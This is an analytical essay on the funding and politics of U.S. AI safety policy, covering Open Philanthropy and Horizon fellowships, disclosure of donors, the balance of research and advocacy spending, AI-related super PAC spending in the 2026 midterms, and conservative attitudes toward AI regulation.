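The awkward evidence on whether candidates were screened for their beliefs is Open Philanthropy's August 2022 program document, which mentioned candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, but also a wish for ideological diversity. These statements do not amount to a test of belief, because a person can be interested in catastrophic risk and think that most of the fear is exaggerated. A program on AI and biosecurity will also naturally look for people who care about those subjects.

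A funder can get a slanted class without testing applicants' beliefs. If applicants read that the program welcomes people with the funder's interests, those who find talk of catastrophe silly may decide they wouldn't fit in and not apply. Horizon later removed the phrase, which could mean that it dropped a preference or that somebody noticed how the phrase looked.

Levine's denial that Open Philanthropy took an active part in screening is also narrower than it sounds. Before Horizon became independent, the people who chose the fellows worked for Open Philanthropy under contract. Open Philanthropy's own staff may well have stayed out of the choices, as Zwetsloot also says, but the funder had written about the kind of fellows it wanted and had picked the person who would choose them.

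The evidence on fellows' views somewhat favors Horizon, though all of it comes from people inside or near the program. A source close to the institute told the Washington Examiner that the fellows hold a wide range of views on export controls and effective altruism, and some have publicly attacked the apocalyptic arguments. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that former employees of large AI companies are sometimes quite critical of those companies. Horizon could settle most of the dispute by surveying applicants' views before selection and publishing how the fellows compare with those it rejected.

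### Ben Buchanan's salary

The best-documented case, Buchanan's work at the White House, does little to support the charge. Records that the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act show that the government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary, so Moskovitz's money did not pay for his time in government.

The remaining links are weaker. Buchanan came from a center funded almost entirely by Open Philanthropy. The newspaper counted $97 million in grants between 2019 and 2021. An official on leave has a reason not to offend the people who fund the job he will return to. Buchanan was less exposed to this conflict than most, since he describes himself as on leave from a professorship at the university.

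The newspaper also reports that Moskovitz invested in Anthropic at about the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the administration, and that Anthropic later supported the kind of chip controls Buchanan helped to design. The order of events makes a financial motive hard to believe. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI only in late 2020, and designing export controls in 2021 to benefit a company with no product would have required remarkable foresight. Anthropic's letter to the Trump administration came about four years later, and the administration rescinded the rule anyway.

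A shared view of policy explains the case better. CSET studied China and chips, Matheny knew Buchanan's work, and Matheny hired someone whose judgment he trusted, as senior officials usually do. Such hiring gives a donor influence if the donor has helped decide who becomes an expert, and no conflict-of-interest rule covers that influence. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and that President Trump had used the same hiring authority. The newspaper's account does not contradict him.

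These facts became public after about five years. Agencies do not have to report such assignments to the government's personnel office, as Senator Ted Cruz noted in a July 2024 letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz asked the Transportation Department to list all the staff it had borrowed and provide the written agreements. He sent similar letters to the Federal Trade Commission, the Commerce Department and the National Science Foundation, according to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*.

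Agencies had met every early deadline in Biden's AI order while hiring only 150 people for AI roles, which led Cruz to suspect that outsiders were doing the work. His own letter contains another explanation, that agencies assigned extra duties to existing staff. He also wrote, citing the *New York Post*, that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of fellows at the National Security Council and the Defense and Commerce departments. The Buchanan records show why such a claim needs checking person by person, since somebody can stay on an outside organization's payroll at no cost to that organization.

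### What CSET, RAND and Horizon disclose

CSET is the easiest of the three to check because it publishes lists of its donors. The lists give amounts only in broad ranges, so only Open Philanthropy's own grant pages show how far its support exceeds $10 million. In 2023 a CSET spokesperson claimed that the center had "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations.

RAND similarly assured Politico that strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its analysis. Open Philanthropy published the amounts it gave, but gifts left to Matheny's discretion are hard to trace after they arrive. Besides asking about money, Cruz asked Matheny in September 2024 to identify every RAND employee, fellow and consultant who had worked with or for the federal government, according to Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024).

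Horizon discloses more about its fellows than about its funding. Its website lists fellows' names, backgrounds and hosts, which let Politico identify many of them. The claim that nobody tells the public is therefore wrong about who the fellows are. But when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, Zwetsloot did not answer, and Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since the first $3 million.

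Tax filings have since supplied part of the answer. Grantable, a directory that compiles them, records $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million in 2023, about 99% of the total recorded for that year. So in the year when Horizon stressed its independence, nearly all the grant money in the filings came from one couple's foundation. (Gifts that individuals made directly would not appear.)

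The 2024 filings are much less informative. About 95% of that year's recorded money came through two institutions that run donor-advised funds, National Philanthropic Trust ($7.5 million) and Vanguard Charitable ($3.4 million). Their filings list the institution but not the person who advised the gift. National Philanthropic Trust gave the purpose of its grant as "health". The filings don't show whether the money came from Moskovitz and Tuna or from new donors who made Horizon less dependent on them, which is close to what Skaggs complained about. However, donor-advised funds are ordinary and legal, and there is no sign that Horizon chose them to hide anyone.

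Fellows in Congress are even harder to trace, because the Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress and the House does not require the public forms that the Senate keeps. If both chambers published each fellow's sponsor and the sponsor's largest donors, including the people behind donor-advised funds, they would answer most of Skaggs's objection without barring any fellow from working on a bill.

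Disclosure may soon matter more because Anthropic's staff are becoming donors. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimates that the co-founders' pledges alone could be worth $37.8 billion. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* expects Coefficient Giving to be one of two main channels for the new money. In 2023 critics worried that the funder owned part of an AI company. Soon, people who own much of such a company may supply the funder's budget, including some of the salaries of people who advise government on regulating that company. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US already accuses Coefficient Giving of refusing her group money "because they serve Anthropic's interests". She may be biased because her group was turned down, and a funder could have many other reasons to reject a group that wants to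 ban the technology.

The recipients differ in their policies on money from the AI industry. METR, RAND's partner on the Canary project, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with on major risk decisions. The Center for AI Safety, whose sister organization lobbies Congress, has no published policy on gifts from employees of the leading AI companies. Transformer also has a stake in the subject because its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a fact it discloses in the middle of the article.

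## The balance between research and advocacy

Staff at AI companies who plan to give away their wealth will have to choose between funding AI policy research and funding advocacy. In 2025, Jason Green-Lowe argued in a series of seven essays, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, that donors should spend more on advocacy than on research, instead of the reverse. The first essay asked for donations to his own organization, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP). Because he had an interest in the conclusion, his premises and his counting deserve a close look.

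### The argument for more advocates

Green-Lowe starts from the incentives of AI companies' executives, who collect much of the profit and prestige from releasing a powerful model early but would bear only a small part of the losses if it caused deaths or a war. He compares them to the makers of cars without seat belts and of children's pajamas that caught fire. He thinks the courts do little to correct this imbalance. Anyone who wants ChatGPT has to pay OpenAI, but a bystander it harms may never collect anything, because most injured people never sue and most suits end in dismissal or a small settlement.

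He argues that better knowledge will not change these incentives. In his view, executives respond to whoever has power over them, which mostly means a government that passes binding rules.

In his account, research supplies very little of that power. He ranks work by its distance from the goal. Legislators and regulators change incentives directly, advocates persuade them, and drafters write the bills that advocates promote. Analysts who comment on other people's proposals are further away, and researchers who map risks or make forecasts are further still. He put a 73-page RAND report from 2025, on whether AI could cause human extinction, in the most distant group because it mostly recommended more research and gave officials nothing specific to do.

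He based his conclusion about the numbers of researchers and advocates on a comparison with house-building. One surveyor is very useful to a crew of 1,000 carpenters and nearly useless to a crew of one, because the surveyor's work only matters when somebody builds on it. A field with three researchers for every advocate resembles a building site with three surveyors for every carpenter. He also listed eleven "orphaned" policies that researchers had proposed, often years earlier, but nobody had drafted in detail or taken to Congress.

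A little algebra helps to see how much this argument depends on. Suppose that the field's progress is the number of advocates, A, times the effectiveness of each, and that effectiveness rises with the number of researchers, R:

progress = A × R^b

The exponent b measures how much research helps an advocate. For a fixed total staff, progress is greatest when R/A equals b. Green-Lowe counted 3.6 researchers per advocate, which would be the right balance only if b were 3.6. Doubling the researchers would then make every advocate about twelve times as effective, which is hard to believe. If doubling them made advocates 20% more effective, the best balance would be about one researcher for every four advocates. Green-Lowe does not use this formula, but it fits his surveyor example, and under it he is clearly right.

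The formula leaves out the influence research can have without advocates. RAND's researchers, for example, helped the White House with the 2023 executive order when officials asked them to. Green-Lowe could reply that the order lasted only fifteen months, and that laws, which last longer, need lobbyists. California's SB 53 is harder for him to explain. Advocates sponsored the bill, but it also drew on the expert report that followed the veto of SB 1047, so new analysis helped to produce a law after a campaign had failed. The formula also assumes that every researcher would be equally good at advocacy, but Green-Lowe concedes that people who like to read and write alone often lack the temperament for lobbying.

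### How he counted

Green-Lowe looked up the staff of relevant American organizations on their websites and LinkedIn. He counted people with titles such as "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers, and those with titles such as "government relations associate" or "communications director" as advocates. He split managers and support staff according to the work they supported. He left out government employees, most professors, full-time students other than doctoral students with research jobs, technical safety researchers, and anyone who worked mainly on recruitment or fundraising.

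This gave 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates. He did not publish the list because many groups prefer to keep a low profile, though he offered to show it to people with a good reason to see it. Outsiders therefore cannot check his decisions, but they can repeat his method and test how much the ratio depends on some of his choices.

| Change to the count | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
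|---|---|---|---|
| None | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Add CAIP's ten staff, all as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Add the 22 staff of Epoch AI, a forecasting group | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| Add 64 researchers at three British groups | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |
| Treat a quarter of researchers' time as advocacy | 151.9 | 106.4 | 1.4 |

Decisions about whom to include make a modest difference. The last row matters much more, because job titles are a poor guide to what people at Washington think tanks do. CSET's analysts count as researchers under his method, but they also brief committee staff, testify and write newspaper articles against bills.

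Green-Lowe anticipated the objection by assuming that researchers spend 10% of their time on advocacy and do it half as well as professionals, which lowers the ratio only to a little under three to one. Both figures are guesses, as is the quarter in the table. A survey of how these people spend their time would be more informative than another headcount. But researchers would still outnumber advocates at 1.4 to one, so he is probably right that the balance favors research.

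### Grantmakers' backgrounds and methods

Green-Lowe argues that donors who want to prevent a catastrophe pay for the wrong kind of work because their grantmakers come from research and favor what they know. He examined the public résumés of AI grantmakers at five funders: Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Longview Philanthropy and Macroscopic Ventures.

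He found one person with definite experience of political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with a little exposure, such as an internship. Counting borderline cases as half an expert and slight exposure as 15%, he arrived at five political experts:

1 + (5 × 0.5) + (10 × 0.15) = 5

On the research side, he counted fifteen people with mainly research backgrounds, then added each borderline case and three people from the slight-exposure group as half a person each, for a total of nineteen. The resulting ratio is 3.8 to one, but it depends heavily on the weights. Counting only the clear cases gives fifteen to one, while counting everybody with any experience of either kind gives 23 to 16. Some of the borderline cases were jobs that Longview had not yet filled.

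Grantmakers had 3.8 researchers per political expert and the field had 3.6 per advocate, but the similarity does not show that one caused the other. Two facts count against his explanation. Open Philanthropy funded grassroots campaigns on criminal justice and farm animals, so an organization with a research culture can fund political work, though different staff ran those programs. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also backed CAIP and other lobbying groups, even though one of its evaluators told CAIP that they were not a Washington insider and mostly deferred to people who were. Grantmakers' backgrounds may still have influenced close decisions. Open Philanthropy seems to have seen a gap in its political expertise, because it hired a political specialist in April 2025, shortly after turning CAIP down.

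Green-Lowe also complains that these funders have no formal scoring rules. He had spent five years running competitions for homelessness grants, in which a rehousing program could earn up to 3 points for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to 8 for supplying the apartments it had promised. Applicants knew the rules in advance and saw the scores afterward. Open Philanthropy publishes six criteria for AI governance grants, including track record and cost-effectiveness, but weighs them "holistically". Reviewers at the Long-Term Future Fund score applications from −5 to +5 but have no common rule for choosing a number. They approve applications whose average score passes a threshold, which was 2.9 when the fund described the method.

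In a rejection letter that Green-Lowe published, Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its "political aptitudes" and judged that its lobbying record did not clear an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups. These are real reasons, but they don't show where the bar was or how far CAIP fell short of it.

One grantmaker replied that explicit targets would invite abuse. If donors counted meetings, lobbyists would schedule hundreds of worthless ones. Green-Lowe proposed scoring the quality of meetings too. That is reasonable, but a conversation with a Senate aide is much harder to score than apartments are to count, and nobody can count the catastrophes that a law prevented. A fund manager had once suggested to him that donors compare projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, but later concluded that such estimates were too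 difficult to do correctly.

Better scoring also seems unlikely to have saved CAIP. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which rates applicants numerically and was friendlier to lobbying than the other funders, had still made CAIP a low priority for additional money. With published criteria, Green-Lowe would have known earlier what donors wanted, which is a good argument for publishing them, but donors might just have refused CAIP sooner.

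### How much money goes to advocacy?

A former CAIP staff member tried to answer this in 2025. Published grants suggested that less than 2% of spending on AI safety went to direct advocacy, meaning mainly lobbying and the work of 501(c)(4) groups. Since donors don't publish every grant, the staff member gave a range of 1% to 15% and was 90% confident in it. Somebody familiar with the funders suggested 1% to 10%, with 2.5% as a best guess. Total spending on AI safety was uncertain too, at somewhere between $400 million and $2 billion a year, with $800 million as the best guess:

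0.025 × $800 million = $20 million a year

Combining the extremes gives a range of $4 million to $300 million, so the $20 million is only a rough midpoint. Staff numbers offer a partial check. CAIP needed at least $1.6 million a year for a staff of ten, or $160,000 each. At that rate, Green-Lowe's 55.75 advocates would cost about $9 million. Other groups pay more and buy advertising, so $20 million is believable, but $300 million would be very hard to reconcile with so few people.

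Unreported grants could noticeably change advocacy's share of funding. If donors had made another $20 million of political grants missing from both totals, advocacy would be $40 million out of $820 million, or about 5%.

The definition of advocacy matters at least as much. A narrow measure counts only what groups report as lobbying. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund reported $310,000 of lobbying for 2025, less than half of the $772,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund alone allocated to it that year. A broad measure would add charities that campaign in public, such as those that organize local protest groups or pay for videos about extinction. If $60 million of the $800 million went to such work, counting it would raise advocacy's share from 2.5% to 10% with no change in total spending.

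The 2.5% is also a share of all AI safety spending, most of which pays for technical research and training. By Green-Lowe's count, advocates are about 22% of the people who work on AI governance. Critics who cite the 2.5% as if it described the policy field make the imbalance look much worse than it is in his data.

### The funders' reasons for caution

The former staff member at first thought that funders opposed advocacy, but came to think that most were open to it and demanded very high quality. The funders' main reasons were that a campaign can do lasting harm, a weak group can use up officials' attention, and few people can be trusted to do the work well.

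Lobbying can lock in a bad rule, and it can tie an issue to one party. These risks worry funders more because they are generally unsure which policies would help. Advocates reply that companies and politicians were bringing AI into partisan politics anyway, so abstaining would only leave the argument to others. Green-Lowe adds that requiring a developer to get a second opinion before releasing a billion-dollar model is so mild that it would almost certainly help. He put the industry's cost of complying with CAIP's policies at about $1 billion a year, and calculated that cutting the chance of a billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $1 trillion if a life is worth $1 million.

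The multiplication is correct, but the 0.1 is an assumption, and a law that raised the risk by the same amount would cost $1 trillion. He therefore still relies on judgment to decide whether the effect would be good or bad, and the funders' doubts began with that question.

Representative Bill Foster went to other AI safety events after CAIP's demonstrations on Capitol Hill, which suggests that one group's meeting can make it easier for the next group to get one. But Green-Lowe estimates that the average congressional aide can spare 20 to 30 minutes a year for AI. If so, a single bad meeting could use up the whole year's time. A good meeting may persuade an aide to give AI more time, while a bad one may waste what little there is, and in that case it matters a great deal which group gets the first meeting.

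CAIP spent far longer hiring than raising the salaries, which fits the claim that trusted advocates are scarcer than money. The claim fits less well with what the funders told CAIP. Open Philanthropy wrote that several advocacy groups were doing great work and that there were "not enough donors to fund them all". Longview wrote that AI policy had more promising opportunities than its donors could pay for. Rejection letters are usually polite, so both funders may have overstated this. If they did not, money that could be spent on lobbying was short in early 2025, even while money for research was plentiful.

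### The missing career path

In 2025, Chris Clay counted more than 20 full-time training programs for graduates who want to do AI safety research. Clay knew of three for people who did not want to be researchers, none of which accepted more than 2% of applicants. Yet in a separate survey, 25 leaders in effective altruism had ranked leadership, policy expertise and media engagement as the skills they most needed.

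Clay thinks the research programs turn away applicants who would be mediocre researchers but excellent organizers or lobbyists, and give those they admit a credential that later helps them win jobs that involve no research. An employer choosing a manager may see a former research fellow as committed to the cause and overlook an experienced manager from a technology company.

Experienced recruiters disagreed with part of this. One would choose the former researcher because technical people can learn to manage, but it is very hard to teach a manager enough of the technology to set priorities. The same recruiter pointed out that programs for policy careers already exist. These replies are stronger for managers of technical teams than for lobbyists, who need to know Congress better than machine learning. Clay had spent about 30 hours on the question and claimed only moderate confidence.

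The training gap is clearer for advocates than for non-researchers in general. The former CAIP staff member found more than ten programs that train people for research and none that prepares them to lobby on AI safety. Most of the existing advocates had at least ten years' experience. Horizon's fellows learn how Congress works, and former aides often become good lobbyists, but Horizon does not cover career expenses for jobs at 501(c)(4) groups. Money is available for training in general, since in 2025 Coefficient Giving gave nearly $40 million to MATS, a program for researchers. A lobbying program would be harder to run well, because a trainee who handles a meeting badly can annoy a senator's office, while a bad paper mostly goes unread.

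Jobs also appear to be scarce. A British lobbyist with five or six years' experience who wanted to move into AI safety reported finding one or two suitable openings in up to a year of looking. Green-Lowe wrote in June 2025 that Washington was full of skilled people out of work after the change of administration. If jobs are scarce, a training program would mostly produce more applicants, and donors would do better to fund jobs first.

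### Campaign money in 2025 and 2026

The 2026 congressional elections tested whether a lack of funds had held advocates back, because large sums arrived quickly on both sides. Most of the money came through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

The industry network Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules and opposes differing state laws, started in August 2025. Its largest named donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The network claimed to have raised $125 million by the end of the year, while its main committee's federal filing showed $50.3 million (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). Within months of the network's launch, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation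 (ARI) helped start Public First, a rival network that supports stricter rules.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. The company gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the group not spend it on elections, Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* for The Intercept. That money could pay for lobbying and public education, which Green-Lowe had said were short of funds.

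CNBC added up the spending on federal candidates that both sides had reported to the Federal Election Commission by October 20, 2026. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* gives its figures:

| Side | Primaries | General election |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future network | about $26 million | about $8 million |
| Groups for stronger safeguards | $32.1 million | $6.9 million |

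These add up to $73 million, although the article puts the total at about $78.5 million without explaining the difference. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives higher, later totals for the elections of more than $63 million for Public First and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. Public First reported its own figure, which may include spending that the filings classify differently. Even the $39 million in the filings is nearly twice the $20 million estimated for a year of advocacy.

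Donors were willing to fund political work on AI safety, and they gave money within months once a suitable organization asked. CAIP still closed in the year that Public First began, because it could not raise a budget about one-fortieth of what Public First says it spent. The new money came largely from people connected with AI companies and went mainly to elections, so it did not replace the funding that older funders had declined to give CAIP, a small lobbying group with a licensing bill.

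Campaign spending had mixed results. In the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, a committee in the Public First network spent about $15 million to support Alex Bores, an author of the state's RAISE Act, nearly twice the $8.3 million that Leading the Future spent against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had been the favorite, by 39% to 35%. Nobody can know how Bores would have done if both networks had stayed out.

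Public First did better elsewhere. Ten of its seventeen congressional candidates won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Leading the Future won 41 of 48 races, with two still undecided when NDTV Profit published its count, but many of its candidates were in safe seats. Neither record shows how many results the money changed.

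Winning candidates do not always adopt their backers' views. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favor of state AI regulation. Opinion had moved against the industry by then, and money was clearly no longer what limited it. Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future still held $34 million in cash shortly before the vote.

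In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argues that safety advocates are approaching the same point. He expects employees of AI companies to have far more money to give once those companies go public, but he thinks only a handful of organizations can use it. To do so, a group needs a reputation in Washington, senior staff already trusted there, and messages it has had time to test. When Anthropic looked for a group to fund, he writes, only a few established 501(c)(4)s had credible political operatives in charge.

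Concentration also makes opposition easier. If all the safety money passes through a few groups, opponents know whom to attack and can cancel out a large campaign with a smaller one, as he thinks happened to Bores. He says these fights have led some candidates to avoid AI altogether. The funders' old fear of backfire was similar, but they worried about weak groups, while he blames having too few.

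Leicht gives the example of the Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would have turned the strictest state rules on frontier AI into federal law and, in exchange, overridden many other state AI laws. ARI ran advertisements against Trahan that did not mention the draft's safety provisions. Leicht admits that he liked the draft and that it would probably have failed anyway. ARI may have been right to hold out for a better deal. But he argues that no comparable group existed to take the other side, so a politician who wanted such a compromise had little support from safety advocates. ARI was also the lobbying group that Open Philanthropy had chosen to trust, so the funder's careful selection did not prevent a bitter fight.

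Defenders of the existing groups answer that one well-funded strategy is more likely to elect allies than many small ones. Leicht replies that money does the most good early, when it persuades politicians to care about the issue and gives them a message that suits their voters. After that, he argues, more money goes into winning elections, where $15 million was not enough for Bores. Leicht's evidence is mostly one primary and his own knowledge of Washington, and he does not say how many groups there are or how much money each could use.

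He wants future donors to publish their priorities and promise money now, so that new groups can hire and build a reputation before the large gifts arrive. CAIP's history suggests he is right about the lead time. CAIP took nineteen months from its launch to reach a staff of ten, and it did most of that hiring while money was easy to raise.

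## Weak ties with conservatives and with civil rights groups

In November 2024, just after Republicans won the White House and both chambers of Congress, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote that most people in AI governance, whoever funded them, were personally left of center and had more contacts on the left than on the right. He did not regard reducing catastrophic risk as a liberal or a conservative goal, and he said almost all the American policy work his team supported was nonpartisan or bipartisan. He therefore called work that engaged conservatives "especially urgent and neglected", and his team regularly recommended it to several donors.

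A reader noticed that he had not named Good Ventures among those donors. Muehlhauser then confirmed that Good Ventures had told his team "some time ago" that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He did not say which kinds, but he called the boundaries fuzzy and thought they might shift. He also rejected a rumor that Good Ventures avoided anything even slightly right of center. It was, for example, funding Horizon, whose fellows work for both parties.

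The final "exit" grant that Good Ventures made in July 2024 to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, fits this account. Politics may not have been the reason for ending support, since Good Ventures was leaving other organizations at about the same time. Critics on the same forum blamed Dustin Moskovitz's politics, guessing that he did not want his name attached to conservative causes. Nobody has shown this, but Moskovitz did pledge $20 million to help defeat Donald Trump when Trump first ran for president, according to the Washington Examiner.

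### Too few groups, or too little money?

Muehlhauser denied that the limit mattered much. His team had searched for right-of-center opportunities for years and found only a few that it expected to do enough to reduce catastrophic risk. He said that millions of dollars, maybe tens of millions, were available for such work, and he invited people to apply.

The critics replied that a donor's limits affect which proposals get written. They estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser disputed that figure, particularly for his own team, but he had also said that the other donors he advised turned down most of his recommendations. A founder who expected to depend on those donors had a good reason to start a different kind of group.

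Some invented numbers show where the two sides disagree. Suppose that Open Philanthropy's staff would recommend either a centrist group or an equally good conservative one with a probability of 60%. If Good Ventures accepts every recommendation of the centrist group, that group has a 60% chance of a grant. If the conservative group must go to other donors, who accept 40% of recommendations, its chance is

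0.6 × 0.4 = 24%

Although the staff judge both groups alike, the conservative founder is less than half as likely to be funded. Muehlhauser answered that his team had consistently helped right-of-center work find funding. If so, the acceptance rate for that work is close to 100% and the gap nearly disappears. The dispute therefore depends partly on that rate, which critics can only guess at unless Open Philanthropy publishes it.

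Even the acceptance rate would not settle the matter, because it counts only people who applied, and conservatives who had heard the rumor might never have applied. Asking conservatives in technology policy whether they had considered starting an AI group, and what stopped them, would give better evidence. The timing of proposals would also help. If good proposals were already rare before Good Ventures set its limit, the limit cannot explain the whole shortage. If credible proposals arrived soon after Muehlhauser advertised the money, that would suggest people had been holding back, although the election had also just given everyone in Washington another reason to work with Republicans.

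Critics also argued that Open Philanthropy's staff did not know the people who could have done this work, because of earlier choices about whom to fund and train. Acceptance rates would not show this problem. Muehlhauser's own description of the field makes it plausible, since left-of-center people with left-of-center contacts will hear about fewer promising conservatives, however sincerely they search. Another reader did not blame a donor for declining work that conflicts with its values, but thought a donor this dominant should state its limits openly so that others could fill the gap.

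### Attacks from the administration and its allies

Republican hostility to the network began before Trump returned to office. In late 2024, Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department to look into the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British grantee of Open Philanthropy. He wanted to know whether foreign groups had lobbied on AI without registering as foreign agents, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*. Cruz also investigated federal staff whose salaries were paid from outside the government.

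The most direct attack on Open Philanthropy came from David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, who wrote in November 2025 that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced the $1 billion figure Sacks used to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who maps groups concerned with AI risk. She had identified Open Philanthropy as "by far" the largest donor. Its spokesperson replied that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of the risks and that it supported nonpartisan work.

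Weiss-Blatt's total covers efforts to study or reduce existential risk, so it includes research as well as publicity. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The poll shows that Americans are warier, but not why. To blame the donors, Sacks would need to show that people trust AI more in similar countries where the donors spent little, or that Americans trusted it more before the donors began spending.

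During a February 2026 dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic over how the military could use the company's models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, according to the text posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Department of War*. Hegseth was criticizing Anthropic, but others soon linked the company to Coefficient Giving. *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by the Trump-allied Bull Moose Project, puts Moskovitz and Coefficient Giving at the center of a single network with Anthropic's founders. Among other things, it accuses the network of using fellowships to place sympathetic staff in Senate offices and federal agencies.

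More than 85% of the $43 billion is money that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away, and nobody knows how much of it will go to AI policy. The Bull Moose Project also says that Moskovitz has made $135 million in political donations, all to Democrats. Those personal donations are separate from the grants, but they make a nonpartisan program hard to defend to a Republican. The Bull Moose Project is partisan too. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* points out that it shares an address with, and has financial ties to, the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees.

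The White House took up the attacks in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned in alarm and Dario Amodei called for slower development. Trump called AI risk a "HOAX" and blamed "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause", according to *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* in The American Conservative. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an online campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reported that official Pentagon accounts contrasted Americanism with effective altruism and that a White House memo called the movement globalist and cult-like. Trump's allies were also attacking Amodei personally, according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026).

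In the same memo, White House staff accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families", mocking its interest in animal welfare. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misread and that it could explain them better (AFP, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). Better explanations may not help Coefficient Giving much, because its critics object to Moskovitz's political party as well as his philosophy. According to Forlini's *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026), some critics thought the campaign against effective altruism was meant to distract from public concern about AI. Even The American Conservative called effective altruism a "boogeyman" and said the White House's message was less organic than the public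 worry it was meant to explain away.

### Republican contacts and conservative worries

Some groups in the field had Republican contacts by then. By the Washington Examiner's count in late 2025, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken Horizon fellows. The AI Policy Network and the Future of Life Institute, which relied mostly on other donors, worked openly with Republicans.

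In the summer of 2025, a proposal to bar states from regulating AI for ten years tested those contacts. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, campaigned against it, and some Republicans were growing nervous about AI's risks (Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety*). Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, moved to strike the ban from a larger bill, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to one. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network told Transformer that by about 1 a.m. everyone had realized "the votes weren't there" for the ban (*How MAGA learned to love AI safety*). The margin was too wide for any single lobbying group to claim that it decided the result.

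Conservatives mostly came to the subject for reasons of their own:

- Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Georgia congresswoman, warned of mass unemployment among working-class Americans.
- Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, objected to companies testing chatbots on children.
- Bannon predicted a "techno-feudalism" in which ordinary people would become digital serfs.
- Senator Josh Hawley attacked what he saw as the technology elite's wish to remake human beings.

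Mint's *MAGA is divided over the promise and perils of AI* sorts these complaints into practical and spiritual ones. None of them is mainly about human extinction. In November 2025 Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, said that Trump needed to hear from religious Americans, workers and child-safety groups. An Edelman poll that month found that only 17% of Americans wanted more AI in everyday life, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*.

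By 2026 these worries had produced organized demands. Sacks left his White House role in March, and a safety movement was growing among Trump's supporters (Institute for Family Studies, *Could MAGA Turn Trump Against AI?*, 2026). In May more than 60 of the president's allies asked him to test and approve the most powerful models before release (Axios, *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*, 2026). This was close to licensing, which the Center for AI Policy had failed to persuade Congress to adopt. Bannon signed, along with Amy Kremer, a longtime Tea Party activist who chairs a new group called Humans First. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also lists Toscano, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute. Trump's order the next month provided only for voluntary testing.

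By August The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* counted Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah among the skeptics, as well as populists like Hawley. In September Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders headlined a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. Conservatives argued over regulating AI at a forum in Dallas that month, and the headline of Smith (2026), *AI loses a Dallas debate*, indicates that he thought the side favoring regulation had won.

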